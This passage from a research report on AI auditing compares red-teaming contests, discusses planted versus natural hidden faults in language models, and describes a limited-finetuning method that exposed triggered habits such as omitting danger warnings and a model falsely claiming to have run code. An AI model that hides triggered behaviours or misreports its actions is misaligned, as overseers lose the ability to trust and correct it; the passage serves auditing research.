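These totals are not enough to tell whether new kinds of fault kept appearing as more people joined. That would require a running count of distinct faults, taken for example after every hundred participants. Microsoft's 370,724 attempts could contain thousands of different ideas or small variations on a few. At DEF CON and in Microsoft's contest, the organisers decided beforehand what would count as a success, so extra participants could find new routes to a known kind of fault but had little reason to report an unfamiliar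 one. The gpt-oss contest was better designed for finding unfamiliar faults, but its 600 submissions could still describe far fewer than 600 faults.

The best evidence on added participants therefore still comes from software, in Maillart and colleagues' study of bug bounties.

### Planted faults and natural ones

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model in one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of its internal activity, while a fault from ordinary training may be more spread out. But planted faults can also be harder to find, because the people who plant them may be trying to defeat the auditors, as the team that prepared the models for Taylor and colleagues was.

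In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) studied both kinds of fault. They reasoned that if a model already behaves badly in some rare situation, it should need less retraining to behave that way everywhere. They trained models on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour and let only a small fraction of the weights change.

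The first test used five pairs of small models. One model in each pair had a planted habit, such as leaving out warnings about danger, that appeared only under certain instructions. Ten existing testing methods, which produced 10,000 answers in total, could not distinguish the models with planted habits from the others. Retraining 5% of the weights distinguished the two models in every pair.

Kane and colleagues then tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sometimes says it has run code when it has not. Nobody planted this fault, and the team's own test prompts did not reveal it. It was known only because other researchers had run a very large automated search for prompts that produced it. After limited retraining, the model showed the behaviour 64% as strongly as it did when all the weights could change. For two comparison behaviours, lashing out at the user and recommending hard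 drugs, the figure was zero.

The large search had found no prompts for either comparison behaviour, so the two methods' results agree. But both methods could have missed a rare situation in which the model recommends hard drugs, and there is no answer key to check them against. The retraining method also requires the auditor to suspect a behaviour beforehand, although examples on a related subject were enough for seven AuditBench models.

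Success rates on planted faults give a rough idea of how reassuring a failed search should be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model has a hidden fault, and an audit finds nothing. If the audit finds such faults 51% of the time, the average for the easiest AuditBench group, the chance that the model has a fault falls to about 33%. At the 22% rate for the hardest group, it falls only to about 44%. Nobody knows which of these is closer to the success rate for natural faults.
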